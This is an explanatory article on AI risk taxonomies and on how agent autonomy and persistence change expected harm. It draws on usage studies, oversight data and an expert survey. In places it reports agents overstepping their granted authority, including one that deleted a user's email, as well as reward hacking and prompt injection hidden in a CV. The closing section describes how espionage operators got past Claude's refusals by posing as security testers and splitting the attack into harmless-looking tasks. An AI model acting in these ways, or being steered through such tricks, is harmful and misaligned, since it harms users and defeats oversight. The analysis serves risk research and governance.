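# AI Risk Categories and AI Agents: How Autonomy and Persistence Change Malicious Use, Discrimination, Loss of Control and Other Risks

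## What do AI risk taxonomies sort, and what is an AI agent?

An AI risk is a possible harm from building or using artificial intelligence, and a risk taxonomy sorts such harms into named categories. Six categories recur in research, company policy and law: malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risk, loss of control and threats to national security. Most of these taxonomies were written with chatbots or prediction models in mind, where a person reads the output and decides what to do. An AI agent instead pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools such as a web browser or an email account, and it may run for hours or weeks with little supervision. Whether the older categories still describe the dangers depends partly on what they sort, which is less uniform than it appears from the lists.

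### What a taxonomy is for

A risk taxonomy helps people find risks and assign responsibility for them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers use one as a checklist in design reviews. A company about to release a hiring tool, for example, can check whether the tool could cause each risk on the list. The paper also suggests that regulators sort risks by cause before choosing a remedy. A training requirement may help when a human decision produces the harm, but a technical standard may do more when the harm comes from the system's own action.

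A taxonomy should also help its users set priorities, but a list of category names helps less with this. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and a category name gives neither.

A taxonomy also has the more modest benefit of separating problems that people often call by the same name. In an example from Slattery and colleagues, "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to citizens' freedom from government surveillance. Two committees could agree to "address privacy" and mean different problems.

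### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest attempt to organise these lists is a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain with several partner institutions. Slattery and colleagues retrieved 17,288 records from literature searches, kept 43 documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks, and later added 31 that experts recommended. From these 74 frameworks they extracted 1,725 risks, verbatim where possible. The collection keeps growing. In April 2025 it held only 1,612 risks, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on how organisations govern the identities and access rights of AI systems. The April update also added a subdomain for risks that arise when several agents interact.

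The team built two schemes to sort the collection. The causal scheme classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional), and whether the risk arose before or after deployment, when the system goes into use. Each of the three classifications also has an "other" option for unclear cases and for harms that people and AI systems cause together.

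A criminal who has a chatbot write scam emails is coded as human, intentional and post-deployment. A screening model that marks down women because past recruiters did would normally be coded as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. But a person chose the training data before deployment, so the same harm could also be coded as human, unintentional and pre-deployment.

If a system disables a monitor as a step towards its goal, the event counts as "intentional" under this definition, which requires neither malice nor a mind.

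Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks in this way. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. Intentional and unintentional causes each accounted for 35%. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it. These percentages depend on which risks framework writers chose to list, so they don't show where most harm occurs.

The domain scheme sorts by the kind of hazard or harm, into seven domains with 24 subdomains:

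- Discrimination and toxicity: unfair treatment or misrepresentation of groups, exposure to toxic content, and systems that work worse for some groups than for others.
- Privacy and security: leaking or inferring personal information, and weaknesses that attackers can exploit in AI systems.
- Misinformation: false or misleading output, and the slow pollution of the information that a society shares.
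- Malicious actors and misuse: disinformation and surveillance at scale, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud or targeted manipulation.
- Human-computer interaction: overreliance on AI systems, and loss of human agency as people hand over decisions.
- Socioeconomic and environmental harm: concentration of power, inequality and worse jobs, devaluation of human work, competitive races, governance failure, and environmental damage.
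- AI system safety, failures and limitations: systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, lack of transparency, the welfare of AI systems themselves, and multi-agent risks.

Citing these subdomains by name avoids confusion over their numbers. The database's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks as 4.3, but the paper reverses the two numbers.

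The fourth domain, "malicious actors", is an odd fit because the scheme is meant to sort risks by their effects, and this domain names the people who cause them. A fake news campaign could go there or under misinformation, depending on whether one focuses on its author or its audience. Slattery and colleagues accept such overlaps and let a risk span several domains. That is sensible for a search tool, but the domains can't be used to add up totals because some risks would be counted more than once.

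The repository is very useful for finding risks, because it covers 24 subdomains while the average framework in it covers only eight. It is less useful for setting priorities, since the team didn't record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. Nobody outside the team has yet tested whether independent users would sort a new risk the same way. The underlying literature also has little on agents. Multi-agent risks appear in 7% of the frameworks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly criticizes most general-purpose risk management frameworks for giving limited attention to the particular problems of agents.

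### Three groups instead of seven domains

Bengio and colleagues use a much shorter scheme. Their report is a review of evidence for policymakers, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it has three groups:

- Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour and loss of control.
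- Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on people's capacity to make their own choices.

The dividing line between the first two groups is whether somebody meant the harm. Systemic risks come in on another principle: they arise from widespread use and from the changes it brings to behaviour, organisations and social structures, even if every single system works as intended. (The EU's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a different meaning, tied to the most capable general-purpose models.)

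Discrimination has no section in this scheme. The 2025 edition of the report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but for 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the rest to other assessments, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The three groups are therefore not a complete list of AI risks.

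The table shows where each of the six categories fits in both sources. Slattery and colleagues coded individual risks, not these six categories, so the causal column gives the typical case for each category, inferred from the repository's definitions.

| Category | What the name picks out | Domains in the MIT repository | Typical causal coding | Group in the safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | A cause: someone's intent to harm | Malicious actors and misuse | Human, intentional, after deployment | Malicious use |
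| Algorithmic discrimination | A type of harm: unjustified worse treatment because of a protected trait | Discrimination and toxicity | AI, unintentional, after deployment | None in the 2026 edition |
| Transparency failure | A lack: missing information about what a system is, what it did or why | AI system safety (lack of transparency); partly governance failure | Human or AI, any intent, either phase | None; appears as an obstacle to managing risk |
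| Systemic risk | A scale: a whole market, institution or society | Socioeconomic and environmental harm; also multi-agent risks and pollution of shared information | Often "other", because many people and systems contribute | Systemic risks |
| Loss of control | A condition: people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system | AI system safety (conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities); partly loss of human agency | AI, either intent, after deployment | Malfunctions; the gradual form partly under systemic risks |
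| National security threat | A target: the security of a state | No single domain; chiefly cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Any | None; the main examples sit under malicious use |

The second column explains much of the confusion in debates about these categories. Malicious use refers to a cause of harm, while national security refers to what is under threat, so an attack by a foreign intelligence service on a power grid belongs to both. A criminal who cheats a pensioner out of her savings commits malicious use but doesn't threaten national security. If an agent shuts down the same grid by mistake, it threatens national security even though nobody intended harm. The categories sort risks by different criteria, so one incident can correctly appear in four rows.

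Bengio and colleagues divide loss of control between two categories. They put active loss of control, in which systems come to operate outside anyone's control and recovery is extremely costly or impossible, under malfunctions. They treat passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control, partly under systemic risks. The two would call for different warning signs, since an engineer might detect the active kind in a log file but would not find the passive kind there.

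### What makes a system an agent

The word "agent" has no accepted definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's definition concerns the result for the user, while Anthropic's concerns how the system works internally, so a fixed script that files expense claims might meet only the first.

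Rating systems by how agentic they are avoids arguments over exactly which ones count as agents. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven influential definitions of an AI agent and drew four properties from them, each rated from 0 to 5.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. At level 1, the system automates a single task under direct oversight. At level 3, it does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At level 5, it needs no human involvement.

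Goal complexity describes the goals a system can pursue. A system with a low score pursues one goal by a direct route, while one with a high score breaks a goal into many subgoals, then orders and balances them.

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. A program that only plays Go scores 1, and one that could do every kind of human cognitive work would score 5.

The fourth property, efficacy, is the system's effect on its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score it by combining how much the system can change with where it acts. A system that only observes scores 0. Otherwise the matrix amounts to a simple sum:

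$$E = \text{impact} + \text{setting}$$

Impact runs from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive). Setting is 0 for a simulation, 1 for a "mediated" environment, where effects reach the world through people, and 2 for the physical world. A constrained robot scores 3 (1 + 2), the same as a system with intermediate influence over people's actions (2 + 1).

The matrix has no clear place for agents that do office work. An agent that sends a rejection email touches nothing physical, yet its output reaches the applicant without passing through a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel briefly acknowledge the problem when they score Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, describing its environment as mainly mediated, with some capacity to act more directly through software. Most of the agents that companies now sell act through software in this way.

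Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare this model, which has tools, with ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot. Newer systems have long overtaken both, but the comparison still illustrates how an agent can differ from a chatbot. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. The model with tools scores one point higher on each of the first three and the same on generality. The two systems also differ in their underlying model, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the more general point that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools, its memory and where people deploy it.

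In this account, memory counts towards goal complexity and has no scale of its own, because a system that remembers can carry out a plan over time. Lassiter and Bent come closer to treating memory separately with a dimension they call temporal coherence, which means consistency across memory, context and intent. Persistence is broader than memory or temporal coherence. It covers how long a system keeps running and how far memory, files or credentials carry its state from one task to the next. An agent can be persistent without being coherent, for example if it loses track of its task but still holds a working password.

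*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, turned the four properties into tests for choosing which products to include. A product had to take a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, choose among its tools, and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be publicly available and show some sign of importance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Thirty products passed. Write access is a good rough test of whether a product is an agent, because a chatbot that only converses doesn't have it.

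### Five roles for the user

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading companies' in-house agents, traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work through the levels of driving automation. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which defines each level by what is left for the user to do.

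Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels of autonomy with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model and tools are the same at every level.

1. As an operator, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted, splits the work with it, and can take over any part at any time.
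3. As a consultant, the user gives preferences and comments while the agent leads. The user can pause the work and ask for changes but may have no way to take over directly.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential step.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. There is no other control.

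Autonomy is therefore a design decision. Developers can make a very capable model wait for permission before every click, or let a weak one run unattended. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Agency grows with the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. A regulator could restrict either autonomy or agency.

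The levels describe how an agent is designed, which can differ from how it is used. Feng and colleagues worry about approvers who rubber-stamp whatever appears on the screen. A level 4 agent stops for permission, but if it always gets permission within a second, it operates at close to level 5.

A product's level on the scale can also change. Staufer and colleagues place chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Many business platforms are at 1 or 2 while an employee sets up the agent, then at 3 to 5 once it runs, when a new email or a database change can start it with no person involved. ChatGPT Agent answers questions and takes actions on websites in the same window, so users may not notice which of the two they have just requested.

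### One hiring task, done twice

Suppose a firm gets 200 applications for a bookkeeping job. The case is hypothetical but ordinary, since the developers of 11 of the 30 products in the index advertise automation of business functions such as human resources, sales and support.

In the first version, a recruiter pastes the applications into a chatbot, a few at a time, and asks for a summary and a ranking. She reads the response, disagrees about some candidates, and invites eight people to interview from her own email. She is the operator in Feng's sense, and the chatbot affects applicants only through what she does. This is a limited safeguard, because she may simply copy the ranking when she is busy, a habit known as automation bias. But she can still stop at any point, and the chatbot does no further work after she closes the conversation.

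In the second version, the same model has access to the firm's mailbox and calendar and keeps a file of notes. The recruiter instructs it once, to find suitable candidates and book the interviews by the end of the month. From then on, each application starts the agent. It opens the CV, scores it, adds a line to its notes, and either offers an interview slot or sends a rejection. It can answer an application that arrives at two in the morning within a minute. In the spring, the firm needs a payroll clerk. Before opening the first CV, the agent reads its old notes, where it wrote that applicants with career gaps tend to drop out.

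Several of the six categories now apply to an agent managing a single mailbox. If the model ranks older applicants too low, it does so as both a chatbot and an agent, but the agent turns the low score into a rejection that no person has read, and its note about career gaps may carry a bias into the next vacancy. An applicant might hide a line of text in a CV telling the system to rank it first, which is known as prompt injection. The chatbot would produce a suspicious ranking, but the agent can also access everyone else's correspondence. A rejected candidate who asks for the reason will get an answer only if somebody kept a usable record. If hundreds of employers run agents on the same model, all of them may reject the same person, which begins to look like a systemic problem.

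An agent that kept emailing candidates after the recruiter cancelled the search would be a small control failure. It would fall far short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, since someone could revoke its password. The same fault could be a national security matter only if the employer were a defence contractor, because that category depends on what could be damaged.

The recruiter could also keep the agent and act as an approver, who sees each rejection before it is sent, or as an observer, who sees them afterwards in a log. Working out how autonomy and persistence change the likelihood or severity of harm in such cases requires comparing the same model on the same 200 applications, with and without the agent's freedom to act. Comparing the agent with a perfectly fair recruiter would be unfair to the agent, because the first version of the example had no such recruiter.

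## How can autonomy and persistence raise or lower a risk?

The hiring agent can do more damage than the chatbot even though both run on the same model. It acts directly, without a recruiter in between who might stop a mistake. It takes dozens of steps to fill a vacancy, and any of them can go wrong. It keeps its notes and mailbox password after the task ends, so an error can persist. The firm can also run ten copies for little more than the price of one, and all ten would repeat the mistake.

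An agent can also be safer than what it replaces, for example if it reads the two-hundredth CV as carefully as the first. The net effect depends on how much each of these factors changes, so rough numerical estimates help.

### Origins of the argument

Two papers from 2023 made most of this case before agents were in wide use. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identified four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

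- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on predictions about the distant future.

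For example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and the user may have no control over which papers it includes.

Autonomy is closest to directness of impact in this scheme, and Chan and colleagues don't think it is enough on its own. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making.

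Much of the harm that Chan and colleagues anticipate builds up slowly, through thousands of decisions that may each look trivial but together do lasting damage. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also worry that organisations will each hand over a little more decision-making to AI systems, because the resulting loss of collective control is too small a risk for any one organisation to act on. Other harms would come from behaviour that nobody planned. For example, a system trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

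These were predictions, and Chan and colleagues didn't estimate how much any harm would grow. They also wrote little about persistence. They discussed long-term planning, which is similar, but a stored password can lead to damage without any plan.

The other paper, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines "agenticness" as how well a system can adapt while it pursues complex goals in complex settings with little direct supervision. It calls agenticness an "impact multiplier" because more of it makes AI's effects more frequent, more pronounced and quicker to arrive. The phrase appears in the section on benefits. One example is a radiology tool that writes up scans and asks patients basic follow-up questions, which leaves the radiologist time for many more patients. The same reasoning applies to harms, but a single multiplier doesn't show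 that some parts of a risk can fall while others rise.

A hypothetical failure shows how different parties can reduce a risk. A user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the company deploying it could have required approval for purchases. The user could have withheld the power to buy things, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. A longer refund period would not have prevented the purchase, but it would have reduced the user's financial loss.

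### The arithmetic of expected harm

A simple formula keeps these parts separate:

$$H = N \times A \times p \times u \times L$$

Here H is the expected harm over some period, such as a month. N is the number of tasks, A is the number of actions per task, p is the chance that an action is harmful, u is the share of harmful actions that nobody catches in time, and L is the mean loss from each uncaught harmful action. The first four factors multiplied together give the expected number of harms, which is the likelihood part of the risk, and L is the severity.

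Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks to do in a month. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Outputs or actions per task | 1 | 50 |
| Chance that each is harmful | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful outputs or actions | 1 | 50 |
| Share caught in time | 90% | 50% |
| Expected harms | 0.1 | 25 |

The agent causes 250 times as many harms because it takes 50 times as many actions and weaker review raises the share of uncaught errors fivefold, from 10% to 50%. At $200 per harm, the expected loss rises from $20 to $5,000. The model is no worse at any single step, but even if it gets 99.9% of steps right, a 50-step task has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of including at least one harmful step.

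The factor of 50 overstates the agent's added risk if the chatbot's user has to do the other 49 steps by hand, because people make mistakes too. If the user errs as often as the model and somebody catches 90% of all the errors, the user and chatbot together cause 5 harms. The agent causes 25, and the difference is entirely due to weaker review. Many of an agent's actions, such as opening a file, also can't hurt anyone directly. If only 5 of the 50 could, the agent's total would fall from 25 to 2.5.

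Copies work through N. Ten agents doing ten times the work multiply the expected harm by ten, although no single task has become riskier.

### Errors that last

The formula counts each harmful action once, but persistence can make one action count many times. Suppose an agent writes a bad rule into its notes and then applies it to 20 decisions a day. If someone finds the rule after one day, it has affected 20 decisions. If it takes 90 days, it has affected 1,800. The chance of writing the bad rule is the same in both cases, so persistence has raised the severity of the error by a factor of 90 and left its likelihood alone. (Other agents may also copy the rule, which would spread it further.)

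Standing credentials, by contrast, mostly affect likelihood. A faulty agent or a thief has much longer to misuse a password that works all year than one that expires after an hour. Shkolnikov (2026) argues more broadly in *Artificial Id* that corrupted state and misalignment could also carry over from one task to the next, but his experiment, which simulated a bacterium with a 20-parameter controller, didn't test this.

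Persistence can also prevent harm, because a correction or a safety rule can last as long as an error. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 incident that shows what can happen when a rule doesn't last. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction appears to have dropped out when the system compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent still had access to the mailbox and started deleting messages. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

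### When the factors depend on one another

Averages add up whether or not errors are independent, so the expected total is 25 harms a month in both cases. Independent errors would produce roughly 25 harms every month, while a flaw shared by every copy could produce none for 99 months and then 2,500 in the hundredth. Such correlated failures matter most where a market or public service depends on the agents.

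Multiplying separate averages can also give a wrong total. Suppose an agent makes ten bad payments, nine of $10 and one of $10,000, and the reviewer stops the nine small ones. The reviewer catches 90% of the errors, and the ten payments average $1,009. Multiplying the averages (10 × 0.1 × $1,009) gives an expected loss of $1,009, but the firm loses $10,000. For the total to be right, L has to be the mean loss among the errors that get through, which is much harder to know in advance.

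The number of actions can also affect the share of errors that get caught. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks sent through its public API, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to step-by-step approval becoming impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, longer tasks would bring both more errors and less review.

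Errors within a task are also often linked. An agent that misreads a date may book every interview in the wrong week, which concentrates harmful actions in one task and leaves fewer in the others. It may also notice the first clash and correct the other bookings.

Some accidents have no faulty action to count. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes linear paths to harm from non-linear ones, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex and tightly coupled system, small failures can combine into a catastrophe even when every component seems to work as intended. The formula suits an agent sending wrong rejections, but it would badly underestimate the danger from many agents reacting to one another in a supply chain, because p might look tiny for each of them.

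### How much autonomy users grant

Usage data can replace some of the invented numbers, although most of it comes from one company. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. That makes roughly 40 actions per session, so the invented 50 is realistic for this kind of work. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users with more expertise in the task set off about 12 actions per prompt, compared with 5 for novices.

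Most of these runs are short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds in Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy. The longest turns changed more. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, not just better models.

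Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions users did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a harmful action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

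Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that extended use of AI systems erodes the skills needed for oversight, and that current agent designs do little to support the people overseeing them. Their position paper draws mainly on research into older kinds of automation. Both views could be right, since a user can interrupt more often and still be getting worse at spotting the errors that matter.

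Direct tests suggest that human reviewers miss most dangerous commands. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also tested reviewers on dangerous commands, and they blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the software vendor Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The low initial rate is a bigger problem than the decline, which raised the uncaught share from 83% to 95% and would increase expected harm by about a seventh.

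Expert users can also defer to an agent on questions that have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts, who 86% of the time chose the option their agent had been randomly assigned to favour. All the options were defensible methods, so the trial doesn't measure how often experts catch an agent's errors, but it does show that having an expert in charge is weak evidence of independent review.

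A company can measure how often its reviewers catch errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers harmless-looking proposals that contain a material error, and blocking the proposed actions so that a mistaken approval does no damage. It also recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal.

There is less data on how often agents do something harmful. According to SmarterArticles, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found in October 2026 that agents acted outside the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of test runs. This rate is per run, not per action, so it reflects both A and p. Exceeding that authority also isn't always harmful.

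On severity, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions in a sample of nearly one million tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These averages are reassuring, but an agent that acts often can still take many irreversible actions. The agent in the invented example takes 50,000 actions a month, so at the same rate 400 of them would be irreversible.

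The study has several limitations. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer reviewed them later. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy. The approval figures are also from before August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

### What can lower the total

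Risks to people rise with autonomy if every other factor stays the same, but developers can change the other factors too. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on designing agents for regulated settings, cites the stronger view that these risks always rise with autonomy.

Auto mode, for example, removes most of the permission prompts and has a classifier, an automated filter, screen the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as the reason, meaning that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. In the test Hyrax describes, the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. At the two catch rates, human review would leave about 43 harms in the invented example and the classifier would leave 5.5. So an agent with more autonomy can be safer than one whose user is supposed to approve everything.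 However, Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and an attacker who finds a command the classifier misses could use it against every customer.

Better models lower p, the chance of a harmful action. If p fell from 0.1% to 0.02%, the 25 harms in the example would fall to 5. Part of this gain may disappear as users grow more trusting. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less is a sensible response to a better tool, but it gives users fewer chances to catch the remaining errors.

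Logs do little to prevent a first error, but if somebody reads them, they help people find it sooner. That could reduce the number of affected decisions from 1,800 to 20. Finding a problem helps only if someone can also stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products in their index. Users of five of the 30 couldn't easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result.

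Narrow permissions reduce the number of actions that can cause harm. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, coding agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need approval to submit a workflow or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because an agent that could edit its own configuration file might change its permissions. Approval rules cover every type of action. Users also see fewer prompts, so they may read the remaining ones more carefully.

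Restricting an agent to reversible actions lowers the average loss. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts working by itself when its user has been away for 30 minutes and picks its own tasks overnight. It is about as autonomous as an agent can be, but the policy for the session allowed only inspection, reporting, building tools and reversible maintenance on the local machine, and ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners deciding what to allow also cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened, as well as whether the agent had permission.

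Together, these measures could cancel most of the increase in the example. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate to 0.02%, narrow permissions leave only 5 of the 50 actions able to do harm, and a classifier catches 89% of the errors. The expected number of harms is then 1,000 × 5 × 0.0002 × 0.11, or 0.11 a month, almost the same as with the chatbot. This assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. That may be too optimistic, because a better model's remaining errors are probably the hardest to spot.

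### A baseline from 272 experts

The formula gives a relative change, so it needs a baseline. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of expert opinion, covering 272 specialists from 37 countries and the 24 risks in the MIT repository. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

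For each risk in their own area, the experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no further measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

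The table gives the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome for the risks closest to each of the six categories. The matching is approximate, particularly for dangerous capabilities, which could lead to misuse as well as loss of control.

| Category | Closest risks in the study | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
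| Loss of control | Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| | AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Systemic risk | Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| | Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Discrimination; unequal performance | at least 5% | at least 5% |
| Transparency failure | Lack of transparency | at least 5% | at least 5% |
| National security threat | None; the study treats it as a vulnerable sector | – | – |

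Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The order of the top risks is not very informative, because the mean severity scores of the five most severe ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, and the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks ran from about 15% to 27.5%.

These estimates are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that the panelists were AI risk specialists with no track record as forecasters, that some had nominated themselves, and that they rated only risks in their own fields, which may worry them more than others. In earlier research, domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but they used a much stricter definition that included 800 million deaths. Estimates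 from forecasting platforms were within a factor of ten of the panel's. The 24 probabilities can't be added together, because the repository's categories overlap.

The study didn't isolate the effect of autonomy. Its two scenarios differ in how much people do to reduce risks, and neither specifies how many AI systems will be agents or how much supervision they will have. Experts who expected agents to spread by 2030 presumably included that in their answers, so multiplying the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks by some factor for agents would count part of the effect twice. To measure the effect of autonomy, researchers would have to ask the same experts for two estimates, one for a world where people approve each consequential action and one for a world where agents act alone.

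## Do agents make malicious use easier or more harmful?

A criminal can misuse AI agents in two ways. He can direct his own agent to do harm, such as breaking into a company's network, or he can take over someone else's agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that it will read. The second method, known as prompt injection, needs different defences. An AI company can refuse a criminal's requests or close his account when he uses his own agent, but in prompt injection the account belongs to the victim.

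### Why cheap attempts matter

Agents could increase malicious use even if they were no better than a skilled person at any single step. They work faster than people, and an attacker can run dozens at once. They also reduce the need for skilled accomplices.

A simple model of the attacker's decision shows how much cost matters. An attack is worth trying if

$$q \times G > C$$

where q is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a human crew costs $20,000 per target and succeeds one time in ten. It will ignore any target worth less than $200,000. An agent that succeeds just as often but costs $200 makes every target worth more than $2,000 profitable. These numbers are invented, but there are far more small firms than banks, so a fall in cost could greatly increase the number of attacks. The average loss per attack might fall, because the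 new victims have less to steal.

Accomplices are also a risk to the criminal, because they want a share of the money and might back out or go to the police. If a plan needs five skilled people, any of them can refuse. If an agent does their work instead, the criminal mainly has to get past refusals by the model and the company that provides it.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

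The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and handed them to separate copies of Claude. At its peak, the system made several requests per second, far more than a person could type.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The human operators mostly approved important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Persistence also helped the operators, because Claude kept its context over several days and recorded its progress in files, so they could resume a campaign after a break or pass it to colleagues.

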